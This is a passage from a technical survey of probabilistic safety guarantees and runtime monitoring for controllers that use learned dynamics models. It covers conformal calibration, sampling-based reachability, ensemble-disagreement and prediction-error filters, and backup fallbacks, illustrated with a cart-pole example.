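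Like a count of passes, coverage doesn't limit how bad the missed cases are. *Fundamental Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) notes that an improbable region may extend far beyond the estimated set. In *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis via Diffusion Models with PAC Guarantees*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) limit the volume of such regions by assuming a minimum probability density over the initial states and a maximum factor by which the dynamics expand volume. This doesn't limit how far a region extends, because a long, thin region can have a small volume.

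### Calibration and a change of controller

A calibrated bound applies to the controller that produced the calibration runs. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give an example of a controller that becomes unsafe because it uses such a bound. A model predicts that the state x moves with velocity u, but its real velocity is −(1 + x)u. States below zero are unsafe. The calibration controller always outputs the same negative action, which moves the real state away from zero, so every calibration run is safe.

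The engineer uses these runs to bound the model's error by r, then designs a new controller that should be safe despite errors up to r. At x = 0, the controller must output an action of at least r, which the model predicts will push the state into the safe region. The real state moves the other way and becomes unsafe. The model's error there is twice the size of the action, so it is at least 2r, which exceeds the error the controller was designed to withstand.

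Recalibrating with the new controller would give a different bound and so a different controller. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues handle this loop by limiting how much each update can increase the model's error and by recording new calibration runs between updates. A similar loop can arise when people react to the controller. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025), a vehicle's behaviour changes a pedestrian's, which changes the safety distance the vehicle needs.

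Another approach gives more weight to the calibration runs that the new controller is more likely to produce. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) reports that these weights are hard to evaluate in practice, particularly in high-dimensional spaces. The method generally fails if neither the controller nor the plant is random, because the old controller then never produces the new one's runs. For verification, it is simpler to finish the controller before calibrating, and to record new runs if the controller changes.

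Some calibrated errors transfer better to new conditions than others. Huang and colleagues tested their linear system with extreme initial states and inputs that were rare in the calibration runs. Sets calibrated directly on the states had covered about 98% of ordinary runs. Under the new conditions, those that used a model covered 66.7% of runs, and those that didn't covered 11.3%. Sets calibrated on the model's prediction error still covered practically every run, but they were about six times as large as the others.

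The prediction error changed little under the new controller because, in a linear system, noise contributes to it in the same way whatever the controller does. Only the part caused by model error depends on the controller, and that part was small. A neural model of a nonlinear plant may have much larger errors in states the plant never reached under the old controller, so the cart-pole's engineer shouldn't expect the same result without testing it.

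### Conformal reachability on a cart-pole

Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, combined conformal prediction with reachability analysis on seven simulated control problems, including a cart-pole. They trained a single neural model of the plant alongside the controller, rather than an ensemble. They used 1,000 calibration runs to compute a radius for each time step, so that with a probability of at least 90% the real state would stay within the radius around the predicted state at every step of a run. They then ran the model from 2,000 new initial states and checked whether any of the balls with these radii around the predicted states touched an unsafe state.

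Their cart-pole controller kept a high safety bound for at least 50 steps of 0.05 seconds. None of the five existing training methods they tested gave a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps. Those methods train safe controllers without accounting for verification, so the comparison mainly shows the benefit of including verification in training.

The bound is weaker than "high" suggests. Let v be the share of the N initial states that pass, α the permitted chance that a run leaves its balls, and δ the permitted chance that the sample of initial states is misleading. The lower bound on the probability of safety is (v − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)))(1 − α)(1 − δ). With N = 2,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this bound can't exceed 0.83 even if every initial state passes. Choosing α = 0.01 would raise the maximum to 0.91, but the balls would be larger and fewer initial states might pass.

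If all 1,000 calibration runs were safe, counting them would show with 95% confidence that at least 99.7% of such runs are safe. The conformal method's main advantage is in training, where it steers the controller towards safe behaviour that the model can predict.

The theorem also assumes that the 90% coverage holds for every fixed initial state, whereas conformal prediction provides it only on average over initial states. Subtracting 0.1 from the share of passing states, instead of multiplying it by 0.9, avoids this assumption and lowers the best possible bound by only about 0.3 percentage points.

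### Drawing enough models to land near the plant

Prajapat and colleagues give the fullest positive result for a plant that isn't one of the sampled models. They draw dynamics functions from a Gaussian process fitted to the data and calculate how many draws are needed for at least one to lie within ε of the real dynamics at every state and action. The real dynamics only have to belong to the class of functions associated with the Gaussian process and have a known bound on their norm, which is larger for rougher functions. The scenario approach instead requires the real dynamics to be a draw from the same distribution as the sampled models.

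The proof has three steps:

1. Find the probability that a draw stays within ε of the process's mean everywhere. Before any data, write this probability as e^(−φ(ε)). Data can only raise it, because they concentrate the draws around the mean.
2. Move the target from the mean to the real dynamics. This lowers the probability by at most a factor of e^(−C), where C is half the squared distance between the two functions in a norm that takes the data into account. The engineer doesn't know the real function, but can bound C using the data and the assumed norm bound.
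3. Each draw then succeeds with probability at least p = e^(−(C + φ(ε))), and N independent draws all fail with probability at most (1 − p)^N. For this to be at most δ, N must be at least ln δ/ln(1 − p).

(This version assumes bounded noise in the data. With unbounded noise, the bound on C can itself fail, so the calculation reserves half of δ for that possibility.)

Once one sampled model is within ε of the real dynamics, the drift bound limits how far the real state can be from that model's state. The reachable set after k steps is a union of balls, one around the state that each sampled model has reached. Their radius is (ε + w)(1 + L + … + Lᵏ⁻¹), where w bounds the noise and L is a Lipschitz constant of the real dynamics. (A further factor accounts for how strongly the unknown part affects the state.) We don't need to know which model is the close one, because the union includes the balls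 around all of them.

Each draw stays the same for the whole run, so only the small remainder ε and the noise accumulate from step to step. In a simulated lane change, a method that propagated all the uncertainty step by step gave extremely large sets within 14 steps, while the sampled sets stayed usable for 51 steps. Prajapat and colleagues chose a weighted distance that kept L at 1.0016 for the car, so the error after 51 steps was at most about 53 times the one-step error. For a simulated pendulum, L was 0.96, which limits the accumulated error to 25 times the one-step error over any horizon.

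The number of draws ranged from 70 to 20 million. For the pendulum, 70 were enough to get within ε = 0.002 with a probability of 99.9%. The car experiments used 200, 20,000 and 20 million draws with a probability of 99%, and ε shrank as the number grew. Solving the formula for the chance of success per draw gives about 9% for the pendulum and about 1 in 4.3 million for the largest car sample.

The car's unknown dynamics have three outputs, and a draw succeeds only if all three are close. Each output has a separate 1 in 163 chance of being close, so a draw has about a 1 in 4.3 million chance of succeeding. A smaller ε also raises the theoretical bound on the number of draws, which grows faster than any fixed power of 1/ε for the usual smooth type of Gaussian process.

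Both examples were favourable because physics supplied most of the dynamics and the unknown part depended on only two inputs (the angle and angular acceleration for the pendulum, and the heading and steering angle for the car). Prajapat and colleagues also estimated the probability in step 1 by drawing functions and counting how many stayed close to the mean, so the reported numbers of draws depend partly on simulation.

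### What a deep ensemble lacks

Five draws would not have been enough even for the pendulum. If each draw has a 9% chance of being close enough to the plant, the probability that at least one is close enough is about 39% with five draws and 99.9% with 70. Training more ensemble members would fix this only if each had a known chance of being close enough to the plant.

No such number is available for neural networks trained from random starts. Members with different seeds are independent once the dataset is fixed, so the last step of the proof would carry over. The first two steps would not, because they depend on knowing how a Gaussian process distributes its draws over functions, and on measuring the distance to the real dynamics in a norm that matches that distribution. Ordinary training has no known counterpart to either. For the warming motor, where every member predicts about 0.9u, the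 chance that a new member predicts something close to the hot motor's 0.8u may be practically zero, in which case adding members would not help.

The proof also needs a norm bound and a Lipschitz constant for the real dynamics, which an engineer would have to justify for either kind of model. Calibration data could instead give an ensemble an empirical ε that would hold only for conditions like those in the calibration runs.

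To get the sampling guarantee, an engineer could use a Gaussian process to model the part of the cart-pole's dynamics that isn't known from physics, probably the accelerations of the cart and the pole. If each acceleration had the pendulum's 9% chance of success per draw, both would be close in the same draw less than 1% of the time, and 99.9% confidence would take about 780 draws. Checking the controller on that many models is plausible at a few seconds each. But a verifier needs each draw as a complete function that it can bound over a whole set of states, and Prajapat and colleagues generate a draw's values only at the states along a trajectory. Replacing each draw with a finite formula would introduce another error, and the engineer would have to bound that error and add it to ε.

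## Checking the assumptions during operation

Once the controller runs on the real cart, every step produces a new transition that can be checked against the guarantee's premises. Like the recorded data, these transitions can refute the premises but not prove them.

### Ruling out members

Suppose the guarantee assumes that one member is within ε of the plant at every state the loop visits, and that noise moves the next state by at most w. After each step, a monitor gives every member the recorded state and action, and measures the distance between the member's predicted next state and the recorded one. For the close member, this distance can't exceed ε + w. With ε = 0.01 and w = 0.005, the limit is 0.015, so a single distance of 0.03 rules a member out as the close one for the rest of the run.

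The proofs for the remaining members still hold, and the margin can't shrink, because it is the minimum over fewer members. If no member is left, the premise was false. The bound ε or w may have been too small, the plant may have changed, or a sensor may have failed. The monitor can't distinguish these causes, but in each case the guarantee no longer applies and a fallback has to take over.

Measurement error raises the limit. Suppose each measured state is off by up to v, and that, for a given action, a member's predictions from two states differ by at most K times the difference between those states. The limit then becomes ε + w + v + Kv. With v = 0.002 and K = 1.1, the limit is 0.0192. A monitor without this allowance could remove the close member.

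Each reading of the ensemble needs its own test:

| Reading | What the monitor computes | The run refutes the premise when |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed member | Each member's error at every step | Every member has exceeded ε + w at least once |
| Fixed mixture | The weights that fit all steps so far | No weights are left |
| Switching | The nearest member's error at each step | It exceeds ε + w at any step |
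| Varying mixture | The distance to the hull at each step | It exceeds ε + w at any step |

For a fixed mixture, each transition rules out the weights whose prediction is more than ε + w from the recorded state. The remaining weights form a convex set, so standard software can quickly check whether any are left. Suppose one member predicts x + 1, the other predicts x − 1, and the plant moves up by 0.5 and then down by 0.5. Both moves are in the hull, but the upward move needs a weight of 0.75 on the first member, and the downward move needs a weight of 0.25 on that member. If ε + w is below 0.5, no constant weight fits both.

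Passing these tests doesn't extend the proof beyond step 20. If the cart returns to an allowed initial state before then, the engineer can restart the count from that step, since the same proof covers the next 20 steps.

### A removal rule that keeps the close sample

Prajapat and colleagues built a similar test into a controller. At each step, the controller looks for a sequence of H actions from the current state that is safe under every remaining sampled dynamics function, then applies only the first action.

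After each step, every sample has two predictions for the same future moments. The old one dates from the previous step, and the new one starts from the measured state and uses the rest of the same actions. The rule removes the sample if the two predictions differ by more than cᵢ at any point, where i is the number of steps after the new state:

cᵢ = Lⁱ(ε + w) + 2ε(1 + L + … + Lⁱ⁻¹).

(This leaves out the factor for how strongly the unknown part of the dynamics affects the state.)

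A sample within ε of the real dynamics always passes. At i = 0, the difference between its predictions is its one-step error, which is at most ε + w. After that, both predictions follow the sample's own dynamics. Using the real dynamics instead would change each prediction by at most ε per step, and the real dynamics multiply any gap by at most L. A gap of d therefore becomes at most Ld + 2ε one step later, which gives the formula for cᵢ. By the sampling theorem, at least one sample is this close with a chosen probability, and applying the rule many times doesn't lower that probability.

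The rule compares whole predictions because the controller must always have a safe plan for the next step. The natural candidate is the rest of the old plan, followed by an action that keeps every sample in a set where it can remain. The controller planned with a reserve of c₀ + … + cᵢ₋₁ at step i, so the old plan remains safe for every sample that passes. The plan might be unsafe for a sample that fails, but that sample can't be the close one.

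For neural members, the engineer can simplify the rule by bounding the Lipschitz constant of each member's closed loop. If a member's constant is at most L and its one-step error is at most ε + w, its two predictions i steps ahead differ by at most Lⁱ(ε + w), so the one-step test is sufficient. Prajapat and colleagues give this limit for samples with a known Lipschitz constant. With L = 1.1 and the same ε and w, the limit 19 steps ahead falls from 1.11 to 0.09.

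The algorithm's safety theorem covers only runs in which at least one sample survives, and the algorithm does not specify what to do if none survives. It is also slow, taking about 105 milliseconds for one planning iteration on the simulated pendulum, which is seven times the model's time step. Checking the one-step errors of five small networks would take far less time.

### Noise without a hard bound

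The ε + w test can wrongly remove a member if the noise can exceed w. Suppose a member's error is always exactly ε in the same direction, and the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.0025, half of w. The noise then pushes the member over the limit at least once in 37% of 20-step runs. A larger w would prevent these false removals but would also leave bad members in the ensemble.

The alternative is to accumulate evidence over many steps, as Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026) do in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*. They argue that monitoring a single learned model is uninformative, because the model is almost certainly wrong somewhere and the monitor should therefore raise an alarm. They instead monitor a set of models, which might contain the real system.

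The monitor is a betting test whose wealth starts at 1. Before each step, it assigns a payoff to every possible next state so that the expected payoff is at most 1 under every model in the set. It then multiplies its wealth by the payoff for the state that occurs, and raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α. If the real system matches some model in the set at every step, the probability of a false alarm is at most α, however long the run. The matching model may change from step to step, so this test corresponds to the varying mixture.

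In their example, an agent on a line tries to move right, and the models put its chance of success between 0.65 and 0.85. A bet that multiplies the wealth by 1.1 after a success and by 0.4 after a failure has an expected payoff of at most 0.995 under these models. If wind raises the real chance to 0.95, the wealth typically grows by 4.6% per step and takes about 67 steps to reach 20, the alarm level for α = 5%. With the best possible payoffs, it would still take about 59 steps. A 20-step run is too short to detect this discrepancy, so the engineer would have to carry the wealth over from one run to the next. The method also requires a finite number of states, which the cart-pole doesn't have.

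Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, use a monitor that bets against the certificate instead of the model. The barrier function should not rise on average, so the monitor gains wealth whenever it rises. The monitor works with continuous states and takes less than half a millisecond per step. They point out that an alarm is evidence against the certificate, not a prediction that the system is about to become unsafe.

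### Disagreement before an action

All these monitors require observations of what the plant did. Disagreement among the members can be computed before the controller acts, from their predictions of the action's result. The timing matters because, as *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) explains, a computer can discard a bad command before it reaches the motor, but an error in the model only becomes visible through its physical effects.

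*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) presents UNISafe, a method that uses disagreement within an ensemble to decide which actions to allow. Each of the ensemble's 5 or 10 networks predicts the next compressed representation of the camera images as a normal distribution. UNISafe measures disagreement as the entropy of the averaged distribution minus the average entropy of the individual ones, so noise that all the networks predict alike largely cancels out.

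UNISafe treats disagreement above a threshold as a failure, like a collision. It learns a value for each state, which is negative if even the best actions lead to failure. At run time, a fallback policy replaces any proposed action whose predicted next state has too low a value. UNISafe can therefore intervene several steps before disagreement exceeds the threshold.

Seo and colleagues set the threshold using 100 held-out trajectories of the same kind as the training data. They find the 95th percentile of each trajectory's disagreement values, then use the 96th smallest of these percentiles as the threshold. With a probability of at least 95%, a new trajectory of the same kind will have at least 95% of its transitions below the threshold. This limits false alarms on familiar data but not missed alarms, because the calibration data contain no unfamiliar situations.

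In one test, a simulated car had to stay inside a corridor, and its model learned from 1,000 trajectories that all stayed inside. UNISafe had to infer from disagreement alone that the states outside were unsafe. It correctly classified 95% of the unsafe states and 93% of the safe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states it recognised to 43%, so the calibration was important.

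In a harder test, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. It failed in 41% of 1,000 runs without a filter, in 30% with a filter that ignored disagreement, and in 20% with UNISafe. Using the variance of the networks' mean predictions as the measure of disagreement reduced failures to 18%, but the arm then ran out of time in 28% of runs, compared with 8% for UNISafe.

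### Prediction error after an action

Disagreement depends only on the networks' inputs. If the plant changes in a way those inputs don't show, the members' predictions and their disagreement stay the same. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a model of a simulated car and then added a slippery patch where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. Disagreement was no higher inside the patch than outside, and with UNISafe the car hit an obstacle.

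The paper's own filter measures the distance between the predicted compressed state and the one inferred from the next camera image. This error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the patch. The filter then considers every state within some radius of the next prediction and uses the fallback if any of them has too low a safety value.

The radius comes from adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts a parameter αₜ after every step:

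αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − missₜ),

where missₜ is 1 if the last error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. The new radius is roughly the level that a share 1 − αₜ₊₁ of past errors don't exceed. With their settings, α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.04 and a step without a miss raises it by 0.01. These changes balance when one step in five is a miss. Starting from 0.2, five misses in a row bring αₜ to zero, and the radius then rises to a cap that Cao and Bansal set from calibration trajectories.

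Cao and Bansal's theorem bounds the share of steps in which the error exceeds the radius. In the simulated arm experiment, this share is at most 0.3 + 17/T over T steps, with a probability of at least 95%. The bound is 47% for 100 steps, but for 20 steps it exceeds 100% and so guarantees nothing. The steps with excessive error could also all occur at the most dangerous moments. The theorem assumes that new trajectories resemble the calibration trajectories, which may stop being true once the filter intervenes. They say their method is reactive and provides no formal safety guarantee.

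They tested their filter on a simulated arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When they delayed the camera images or changed the model's time step, the filter had the highest success rate of the methods tested. UNISafe had the fewest failures, but its arm often stalled because ensemble disagreement kept triggering the fallback.

They also replayed recorded actions in 480 runs on a real arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Both filters prevented many failures when the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan. With delayed images, the best of the other methods prevented half as many failures as theirs did. The networks' predictions still agreed in that case, although they were wrong.

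The cart-pole's engineer can use both alarms, since the monitor already computes every member's prediction. Disagreement can warn of unfamiliar states before the cart reaches them, and prediction error can reveal a change that affects all the members alike, such as a warming motor. Neither alarm would warn of an error that all the members share in a state the cart has not yet visited. If the cart jumps to the end of the rail from such a state, the monitor will detect the large prediction error only after the jump.

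### Reaching a fallback in time

An alarm helps only if the plant is still in a state from which the fallback can keep it safe. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) therefore recommends that every monitored condition have a required response and a deadline.

The verified margin may cover the step that triggers the alarm. Suppose the last surviving member has L = 0.9, with errors of at most 0.015 for nine steps and 0.03 on the tenth. By the drift calculation, the plant is then at most 0.113 units from the member's trajectory, so it is at least 0.187 units from any unsafe state. This bound holds only through the tenth step, because nothing limits the error after that.

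How soon the fallback must act depends on the physics. If we ignore the ends of the rail, a heavy cart that can accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared can recover a motionless, uniform 1-metre pole from a lean of up to about 11.7°. That limit drops to 8.0° if the motor does nothing for the first 0.1 seconds after the alarm, and to 4.2° if the old controller pushes at full force in the wrong direction during that time.

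UNISafe can also halt the robot when even the fallback action would lead to high disagreement. Halting may be reasonable for an arm, but the pole falls if the cart's motor stops.

Some methods check the fallback before every action instead of waiting for an alarm. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) review three of them in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*. All three need a backup policy that can bring the plant into a safe set and keep it there. Model predictive shielding, for example, simulates the proposed action followed by the backup policy, and allows the action only if the simulated run stays safe and ends in that set. Otherwise the backup policy takes over, which should be safe because the previous check already simulated it taking over at this point. However, the filter sometimes blocks a controller that would have stayed safe on its own, because only the backup manoeuvre was unsafe.

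*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) applies this idea to learned dynamics, including a cart-pole. An action is allowed only if the backup controller is very likely to return the system to a known safe region within a fixed number of steps. The failure probabilities allowed at each step add up to the total allowed for the run, so a 1% total over 20 steps leaves 0.05% per step.

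These checks also rely on a model, and the alarm may have just shown that model to be wrong. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that a shared model or sensor failure can invalidate both the permission to act and the fallback. If all the members predict 0.9u but the hot motor delivers 0.8u, the fallback's pushes are also 11% weaker than predicted, and the largest recoverable lean is 10.4° instead of 11.7°. The engineer should therefore verify the fallback with a larger ε than the main controller, or base the fallback on physics with known parameter ranges.

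*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) describes a fallback that works without the component that may fail. In the paper's example, a drone lands when the neural network that processes its camera images becomes unreliable. Landing immediately could put it in a tree or on a road, so the main controller always keeps a safe landing area within reach. The fallback uses only measurements that remain accurate without the network. For the cart-pole, a padded bar that catches the pole would need no model, but the engineer would have to count a caught pole as safe.
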